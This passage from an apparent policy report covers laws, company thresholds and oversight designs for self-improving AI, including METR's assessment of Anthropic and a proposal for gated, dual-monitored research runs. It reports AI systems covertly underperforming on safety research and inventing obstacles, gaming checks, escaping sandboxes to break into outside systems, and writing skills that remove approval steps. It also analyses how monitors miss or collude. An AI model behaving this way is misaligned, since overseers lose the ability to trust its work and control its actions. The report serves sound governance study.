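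SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". It requires these large developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is substantial enough for a new report. Each company therefore writes its own definition and is legally required to follow what it publishes. Several companies' frameworks also set capability thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, but the law doesn't prescribe any.

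SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. The framework must address catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company sends summaries of its assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. For recursive self-improvement, this may be the most important duty in the law, because a company can use an unreleased model to develop its successor. But the law concerns only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so an internal agent that leaks contracts would fall far below its threshold.

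New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, including its treatment of modified models and internal use. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

### A new tool every day

Suppose the office assistant writes itself a new tool every day. A software vendor sells the assistant, an employer uses it, and a large AI developer supplies the model. On Monday the assistant writes a tool that converts dates, on Tuesday one that uploads files to a sharing site, and on Wednesday one that ranks job applicants.

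| Rule | Does it apply? | Who must act? | Could someone have described the change in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA plan | Only if the agent is a medical device | The manufacturer | Yes for a narrow, testable kind of tool, but not for a new medical purpose |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Not to the first two tools in ordinary office work, but to the ranking tool once the rules take effect | The vendor, or the employer if it changes the assistant's purpose | Yes for some tools, if the vendor sold the assistant for hiring |
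| EU code of practice | Only if such tools materially change the risks of a model with systemic risk | The model's developer | It doesn't have to be, because the duty depends on the change in risk |
| California and New York laws | Not to these tools, though the developer's own internal use of such an agent could raise catastrophic risks | The model's developer | It doesn't have to be, though the developer must publish its test for a substantial modification |

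The tool from Tuesday could send a confidential contract to the wrong person, but none of these rules requires anyone to test it before use. Data-protection and contract law still apply, but neither includes a process for approving each update to an agent.

Wednesday's tool ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use, but the vendor sold the assistant for office work, which is not. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, whoever changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If the employer asked for the rankings, the employer probably takes on those duties. If the assistant wrote the tool unprompted after seeing a folder of CVs, it is much less clear who changed the purpose.

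The vendor would be in a better position if it had sold the assistant for hiring from the start. It could then have described in its initial assessment a class of tools that may reformat application files but must read only the applications folder, send nothing and leave the ranking of 500 test applications unchanged. An automatic check could apply those limits every day. The exception covers only systems that "continue to learn", and the Act doesn't specify whether writing a tool counts as learning. Its recital 128 describes learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions, which seems to include writing a tool.

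Any significant tool that a medical agent wrote outside the plan would need a new submission. The FDA took 130 days to decide on the Fibresolve submission of June 2025. At one new tool a day, an agent would write another 130 tools during a review of that length.

### Can a plan cover an open-ended agent?

Supporters think advance plans suit software that keeps learning. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that without such plans, repeated reviews could delay improvements that would help patients. According to the paper, the plans should let manufacturers refine their algorithms in response to real-world data without weakening oversight. The FDA is open to automatic updates within guardrails, which supports this view.

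The opposing argument is that a plan can cover only the changes its writer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that developers of innovative systems often cannot predict, when they apply, what changes they will make. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that an FDA plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning", nor for new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* quotes the FDA's 2024 draft guidance for all devices, under which a plan should contain "only a few, specific modifications".

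The FDA wants few planned changes because the impact assessment covers how they interact. Ten changes can interact in 45 pairs, which a manufacturer could examine one at a time. An agent that creates one tool a day for a year produces more than 66,000 pairs, and nobody can describe them in advance because the tools don't exist yet.

A plan could limit what any tool can do instead of listing the tools. The manufacturer would describe a fixed gate outside the agent, such as the one in *Governed Individuation*, and the regulator would assess the gate. This could work for a property that the gate can enforce, such as "no tool sends a file without a recorded approval". However, it would go well beyond the current guidance, under which the manufacturer is expected to link each modification to its own performance test.

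Even with the gate, Tuesday's upload tool could disclose a confidential detail in a file it had permission to send, so the vendor would also have to test how the assistant uses each tool. Automated testing could perhaps run the 299 trials that a 1% limit requires for each day's tool. But each new tool may change how the assistant uses the older ones, so the earlier results might no longer hold.

In a more practical arrangement, the assistant would write tools daily but not use them until the vendor had tested a month's worth together. The vendor could then compare the whole assistant with its original version, as the FDA recommends, and examine the tools' combined effects. The employer would wait up to a month for a useful tool. Any tool with a new purpose would still need a fresh assessment, because the regulator approved the assistant for its original purpose.

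## Company thresholds for self-improvement and METR's assessment of Anthropic

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework but lets them decide when AI-assisted research becomes dangerous. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each set a capability threshold for this research, a level of ability at which the company says stronger safeguards must apply. These thresholds concern AI systems that help build the next model, not agents that edit their own files, such as the office assistant.

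On November 5, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it did not certify that anything was safe. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for self-improvement.

### Three definitions

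The table summarizes OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026), and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (third version, September 2025).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High: AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Critical: AI research is fully automated | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or automation has dramatically accelerated progress | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could do the work of any Google team that improves AI |
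| Measure | For Critical, a superhuman AI scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Replacement at no more than five times the cost, or twice the earlier rate of progress | Early-warning tests and comparison with historical rates |
| Safeguard | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Better security, logging and alignment testing, with published risk reports but no automatic pause | Stronger security, and review of a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
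| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with board approval in some cases | Google's internal governance bodies |

OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its framework remained the foundation of its approach, and Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

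The same measured rate of progress could have very different consequences at Anthropic and OpenAI. Doubling the earlier rate would meet the numerical part of Anthropic's test but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold threshold. OpenAI promises the more drastic response, halting development, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company's framework never defines the safeguards that would let development resume. The framework also leaves "superhuman" undefined, although current models already outperform people at some narrow research tasks.

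### What the revisions changed

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its framework dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision extended its safety-case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its research thresholds, closing an important gap that SB 53 also addresses.

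Anthropic has changed its policy the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

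The policy now commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. In one, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model. In the other, all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe, and Anthropic has not yet made an equally strong case. Neither situation applies in a close race with a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

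Two later revisions changed the definition of acceleration. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. In July, it added that progress must actually speed up. If progress would otherwise have halved and AI assistance kept it at its old rate, the threshold would not be met, even though AI had doubled the rate relative to what it would have been. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue at the same pace. This case would still get some scrutiny, because the policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the training of their successors.

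The revisions clarified the definition, but Anthropic was redefining the threshold while approaching it. Anthropic acknowledged in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

### Faster researchers and faster progress

The difference between productivity and progress is larger than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress consists of a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms:

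3 × 3 = 9

Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9², or 81. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the rest:

81 / 3 = 27 = 3³

Researchers would therefore have to improve algorithms three times as fast as before. How much faster would they have to work? In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

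speed of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling the speed of discovery takes nine times the labour if computing power stays the same. Cotra estimates four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. She then raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner.

She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models. The two figures are surprisingly close, but neither is reliable. Nobody has established that labour and computing power matter equally, and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

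Counting code raises similar problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree.

### Claude's share of the research

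In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own Claude models of how much of the work Claude had led.

The estimate may still be right, and rating errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise this large if the method stayed the same. But models from one family may all tend to give too much credit to an AI contributor, or too little to the person who chose the problem. An outside team could check for this by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings.

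In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, and that research may be almost fully automated by the end of the year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the first quarter was. METR's findings give some reason for caution, because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though researchers at Anthropic told METR that they saw "signs of life."

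### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the company offered the access and supplied free tokens (credit for using its models). METR spent most of them on data analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff at the company between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

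Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject.

METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, a staff survey's sample was too small and its questions were too coarse.

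The public version of the August report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Outsiders could not have noticed the difference without access to the private report.

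### About twice as fast

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval includes 2, so the benchmark data neither establish nor rule out a doubling of the growth rate.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The lower figure would be more accurate only if the first explanation is correct.

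Overall, METR judges, partly from evidence it could not publish, that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. Progress could be slower in real research, which often lacks clear right answers. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, with models already scoring close to the maximum, so further gains are harder to measure.

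METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

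Anthropic's account of an earlier jump shows how hard it is to verify what caused the gains. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as confident that the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, came from human research. Anthropic called its interviews with the people involved its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly.

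### What a reader can check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report without METR's agreement. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to redact information that could accelerate other AI developers.

| Question | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
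|---|---|---|
| Are the models improving faster? | Benchmark results for released models, and METR's published analysis | Scores for unreleased models, and other internal measures of progress |
| Is AI the main cause? | The size of METR's estimate and its stated uncertainty | The reasons for the estimate |
| Did compute growth cause it? | Very little | METR's reading of Anthropic's compute data |
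| Will something slow it down? | METR's conclusion that it found no obvious bottleneck for the next year | The details of possible bottlenecks, and Anthropic's forecasts |
| Was METR independent? | Its disclosures about payment, redactions and a conflict of interest | That it disclosed everything relevant |

The evidence that outsiders can check supports a weaker conclusion than METR's. Mowshowitz accepts that a one-time jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in the pace of progress, could explain the results for public models alone. Scores from internal models make that explanation much less plausible, but outsiders can't test those models.

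Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. A precise account of how a company doubled its pace might help others do the same, which anyone worried about rapid self-improvement should want to avoid. But others besides METR could still see the evidence, since a second evaluator under the same confidentiality rules could repeat the analysis without publishing the details. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the full report.

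METR also discloses its own conflicts of interest. One team member had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR adds that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. The minimum requirements in Anthropic's policy for external reviewers of its risk reports rule out financial interests in the company and close personal relationships with its staff, but don't mention job offers.

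### After the threshold

Anthropic's position changed quickly in November. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that a stock-market filing early that month warned that the company might "imminently" meet the threshold. The filing also disclosed that Anthropic had once noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened. A measure of sustained progress necessarily detects acceleration late, because it takes several new models to distinguish a faster trend from one good release.

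By November 10 the company had decided that the threshold was met. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes the new filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic stated that this model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner notes that both can be true because the policy covers expected as well as observed acceleration.

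Some METR staff had thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold sooner. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted material, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed it.

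Meeting the threshold changes less than one might expect. Anthropic's planned safeguards for this level include doing ambitious security research, logging all critical AI development and using AI systems to search the logs for problems, and systematically testing Claude's behaviour. Anthropic had started the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed another planned safeguard, an automated search for ways around its biological-weapons filters, on October 6.

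External review should be the clearest new duty, but read literally, the policy might not yet require it for a report on Mythos 5.2. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that itself crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has concluded that Mythos 5.2 does not. The policy's list of plans for this threshold still includes external review, so refusing it would be hard to defend. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review at any time.

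Under these rules, reviewers receive the risk report with only legally necessary redactions. They must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their criticisms, including of how Anthropic conducted the review. They can advise, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether development continues. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for continuing depends heavily on competitors posing similar risks.

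### Speed and safety

METR's acceleration assessment measured research speed. It has two parts of a verifiable safety claim, an outside checker and a stated error, but it did not test whether Anthropic's safeguards work or whether any safety property survives from one model to the next. Speed does not show how good safeguards are, since a company could double its pace of research with excellent safeguards or keep its old pace with poor ones.

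In its separate review of the August risk report, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. This is useful evidence about those models, but it doesn't extend to their successors, and faster progress makes each such judgement go out of date sooner. If a year now brings two years' worth of progress, a review every six months has to cover as much change as an annual review once did.

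For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission.

### When AI helps to produce the evidence

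AI systems increasingly help assess the risks they pose. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. METR also relied partly on Anthropic's models, using the free tokens for data analysis. Using models in this way works only if they do the job as well as they can.

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI tested this by giving the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to improve capabilities. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

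The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work, which sometimes involved tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. After a refusal, researchers at least know that the work hasn't been done. If a model quietly stops trying while searching for flaws in a safeguard, researchers may conclude that the safeguard is sound.

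OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The result concerns one model and does not show that Claude behaves the same way or that METR's analysis was faulty. Before relying on AI-assisted safety evidence, any company could test for such a gap by giving the model the same task under both descriptions and comparing the results.

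In its policy, Anthropic recommends that the industry meet very high standards of proof at this threshold, because AI systems may by then do much of the research behind risk assessments and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone.

### Evaluators and employees

Outside evaluators still depend on what companies allow. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and all five have given it access and tokens. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

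OpenAI has been less open to outside checks on self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an external evaluator in the GPT-5.5 system card. Several outside groups had tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities.

A dispute at OpenAI in October raised the question of what employees may tell an evaluator. The company announced on October 9 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account and accuse it of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was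 told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

It isn't clear from the public record who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict what employees share, even with an evaluator it trusts. Sharing information with METR could also be part of a researcher's job and still break a rule about how to do it. But the three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If they are right, evaluators could learn less from employees. This matters because METR's work at Anthropic relied partly on about fifteen interviews.

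Anthropic's policy protects employees from retaliation if they report violations of it. It also rules out non-disparagement agreements that could stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither provision specifies how much confidential detail an employee may give an outside evaluator.

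## The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposal and ethical oversight of code changes

METR could examine and criticize Anthropic, but it had no power to stop anything. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants outsiders to have that power over AI systems that do AI research. Under its proposal, a company could not restart a halted research run until someone on an external panel agreed (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026, *How to govern self-improving AI*).

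Regulators of nuclear power, aviation and finance have always assumed that people can understand the work and keep pace with it, and that someone is accountable for it. Ginns and colleagues argue that self-improving AI undermines all three assumptions. They see no prospect of the worldwide agreement that a moratorium would need, so they plan on the assumption that self-improvement will go ahead.

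### How the structure would work

The research model runs in a sandbox and can act on the world only through a single gateway, which is ordinary software, not an AI model. The gateway allows only operations that people have approved in advance. It records every action in a tamper-evident log, with a copy outside the company, and can stop any action immediately.

Before a project starts, human researchers sort the expected actions into risk tiers. Routine work runs at full speed. Anything harder to reverse, such as a change to the next model's training or to the tests used to evaluate it, needs a written justification and human approval.

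Two AI monitors watch the research model. One comes from the same company and checks every action before it happens. Ginns and colleagues think only a model of similar ability could do this, but they recognize it may share the research model's blind spots or collude with it. The other comes from a different provider. It has to approve everything that isn't routine, and it checks a sample of the rest.

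The outside monitor reports to the external panel, which can bypass the company's board and report directly to a new government body. Any monitor can freeze a run, but only a person on the panel can lift the freeze. People must also approve the creation and deployment of every successor model. Auditors, an escalation team and procedures for whistleblowers support the structure.

Parts of the Centre's proposal have precedents. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommended several layers of defence for AI that companies use internally, including tests before internal use begins. The Centre's proposal goes further by adding checks on individual actions during a run.

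### A routine change and a change to the tests

Suppose the research model submits an edit to speed up a script that loads data for small experiments. The researchers have classed such edits as routine, so once the company's monitor finds nothing wrong, the gateway applies and records the edit. Nobody looks at it again unless the outside monitor samples it.

The model then proposes deleting 40 of the 500 questions in a safety test because they are badly worded. The next model, which is still in training, currently fails 50 of the 500, or 10%. It fails 34 of the 40 questions on the list, so without them its failure rate would drop to 16 in 460, or 3.5%. This proposal might go through the structure as follows:

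1. The research model writes a case for deleting each question.
2. Both monitors examine the proposal, and either can freeze the run.
3. People read the case and decide.
4. If they approve, the gateway makes exactly the deletions they approved and records them.
5. When training ends, people decide whether the new model may replace the old one.

The structure at least ensures that someone sees the proposal beforehand, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's researchers discovered only afterwards that an agent had gamed its check. But reading the research model's case may not be enough, because some of the 40 questions could be bad and the arguments against the others could be persuasive. The reviewers could give all 500 questions to someone who doesn't know which ones the next model failed. If that person objects to questions outside the list about as often as to those on it, the research model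 probably didn't choose the 40 because of their wording.

### Five incidents on paper

Ginns and colleagues tested the structure against five hypothetical incidents, each modelled on something AI systems have done in real experiments. The structure stopped three before they took effect. Because this was a paper exercise, it can't show how often real monitors would miss something or how quickly real people would respond. Three out of five isn't a success rate either, because the designers chose the incidents, but it is more informative than a perfect result, which might only have meant that the incidents were too easy.

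A trial would need to measure how often both monitors miss the same harmful action. If each misses a share m of harmful actions, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

Pr(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions (m = 10%) and their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of harmful actions. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5%. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that using a different verifier does not ensure independence. Two companies' models could easily make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same public text.

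The outside monitor adds much less protection to routine work. If it samples 1% of routine actions, the two monitors together still miss 9.9% of the harmful ones, compared with 10% for the company's monitor alone. Sampling is better at catching repeated behaviour, since an action repeated 100 times has a 63% chance of being sampled at least once, while a single harmful edit has a 1% chance.

A lot therefore depends on how the researchers sort actions into tiers, and they have an interest in finishing their project quickly. The panel could check their work by sorting a random sample of actions itself.

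False alarms could also become a burden. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog's account of a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute to the prime minister, about 30,000 agents work simultaneously on Anthropic's internal platform. If each took one action a minute, they would take about 43 million a day. A monitor that wrongly froze a run once in every million actions would do so about 43 times a day, and each frozen run would have to wait for someone on the panel. The company would probably ask for less sensitive monitors, or the panel might start lifting freezes without looking closely.

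### Reviewers who understand the work

According to ai-monitor, OpenAI reports that each of its researchers directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Even a researcher who spent the whole day reviewing would have only about 80 minutes for every eight hours of agent work.

The risk tiers are meant to make this manageable. If one in 100,000 of those 1.8 million hourly actions needed human approval, reviewers would receive 18 requests an hour. At half an hour each, these would keep nine reviewers busy at all times. If one in 1,000 needed approval, the company would need 900 reviewers, and it would save a lot of money by classing more actions as routine.

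Even when there are enough reviewers, they can approve changes they don't understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that highly automated software development has no step to verify human understanding, even though agents produce more code than people can review. Reviewers may also lose their skills. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) describes a ratchet in which success leads to more delegation, which makes the AI systems more central and leaves people less able to manage without them.

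Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of governance assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Regulators and courts already supervise experts who know more than they do, but only within limits. If a research model were far more capable than its reviewers, they might be unable to evaluate its written case no matter how much time they had.

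The panel could test the reviewers by mixing proposals with deliberate faults into their normal work. If the panel planted 59 faults and the reviewers caught them all, it could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of faults like those. The panel should also count how many sound proposals the reviewers reject. The test can't cover faults that nobody on the panel thinks to plant.

### Approval as a brake

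Ginns and colleagues want humans to approve each successor, both as a check and to slow the process down. *Delayed Neutrons* (Pesce, 2026) compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. When atoms split, most of the neutrons that sustain the reaction appear almost instantly, but a small fraction appear seconds later, which makes the reactor slow enough to control. Pesce argues that similar delays keep self-improving AI governable, and that these delays are eroding. Requiring human approval would restore one of them.

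The delay slows development proportionally more as research speeds up. A two-week approval takes up about a fifth of each cycle if building a new model takes two months, but more than three quarters if building takes four days. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* considers it possible that AI could compress years of progress into months or less. A company would then have the strongest reason to cut the review short when the review mattered most, so the law should probably set a minimum length beforehand.

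### Rivals, the panel and the sandbox

The outside monitor, built by a competitor, would have to read a company's plans for training its next model, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. Ginns and colleagues acknowledge that the company would have to be willing or legally required to allow this. Anthropic withheld METR's most informative evidence from the public partly to avoid helping other developers, so it is unlikely to grant such access voluntarily.

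The panel could run the competitor's model on its own computers, with no connection back to the competitor. The panel would then have to be trusted by both the competitor, whose model it would hold, and the company, whose plans it would see. Using an openly available model would remove the need for the competitor's trust, but that model might be too weak to follow the research.

It would also be hard to keep the panel independent. Its members need to understand frontier research, and many people who do have worked at the companies or may want to. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) describes even METR as having close ties to the industry it monitors. Sawaf (2026) argues that every major approach to AI governance now in use depends on the cooperation of the company it is meant to govern. The Centre's panel would partly address this, because the company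 couldn't lift a freeze or stop the panel from going to the government. But the company would still supply one of the monitors, and its researchers would presumably sort the actions into tiers.

ARI, an American policy group, would instead make the government the main authority. Its plan covers a handful of well-resourced developers that train models with more than about 10²⁶ computing operations. They would report confidentially to the federal government, which could ask a court to block or halt development, internal use or outside use. A court gives the company a hearing and is probably harder to capture than a small panel, but even an urgent order takes hours or days. The two plans could work together, with a monitor freezing the run, the panel reviewing the freeze and a court hearing appeals. Some right of appeal seems necessary, because a panel that could keep a run frozen forever without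 giving reasons would fail one of Rost's tests for an authority, non-domination, which in republican political theory means that nobody holds arbitrary power over others.

Most of the other safeguards depend on the sandbox, because this gateway, like the one in Proof of Execution, cannot control actions that bypass it. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which misconfigured tests let its models reach real systems, and it reviewed them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI's agents also left a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026) describe in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*.

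*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends sandboxes in which research agents cannot access the web or obtain computing power for themselves. A simple program could also try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before every run, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. This check would catch some misconfigurations, but not a connection that opened later.

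The monitors may also be inadequate. The AI Security Institute believes that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### Separating the proposer from the judge

*SFA-Bench White Paper v1.0* (Neal, 2026) proposes a rule that also applies to much smaller systems. A system that proposes a change must not control the judge, the evaluation conditions, the approval process or the record of which version came from which. The procedure includes protected zones, pre-registration (fixing the test before seeing any results), human approval, rollback and circuit breakers. It is closer to a set of rules for accepting improvements than to a benchmark, though Neal calls it one. He doesn't claim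 that it proves a system is aligned or safe in general.

Pre-registration would deal with the 40 questions more simply than a written case. The company would fix all 500 questions before training began. The research model could still report bad ones, but any deletion would apply only to a later generation. Nobody would have to decide whether the model's arguments were sincere. The drawback is that the company would have to judge one model on a test that contains some badly worded questions.

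*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* similarly requires that changes to evaluators be approved by an authority that the update cannot modify or replace. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance* (2026) raises the same concern about systems that help construct their own evaluations. If Neal's rule applied to companies as well as to their models, the Centre's first monitor would not count as independent, because the same company supplies both the monitor and the research model.

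### Who answers for a change that nobody wrote

No programmer wrote the office assistant's skill for skipping approval. The user's complaint prompted it, the employer had allowed the assistant to update itself, and the vendor had designed an assistant that could turn a complaint into a standing rule. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that developers, operators and oversight bodies should each have clear responsibilities that they cannot delegate, and that technical safeguards can't replace accountable human judgement.

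Requiring a signature for each change shows investigators who approved it, but that person may not be the one most responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A reviewer who has to approve 16 proposals in a shift could easily end up in that position. It would be fairer for most of the responsibility to fall on whoever decided how many proposals each reviewer gets and which changes need no review. For the assistant, that is mainly the vendor, which could have prevented any skill from removing an approval step.

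The EU's new product liability directive takes a similar approach. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software as a product. According to its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not the disclosure of a company's lowest price to a client.

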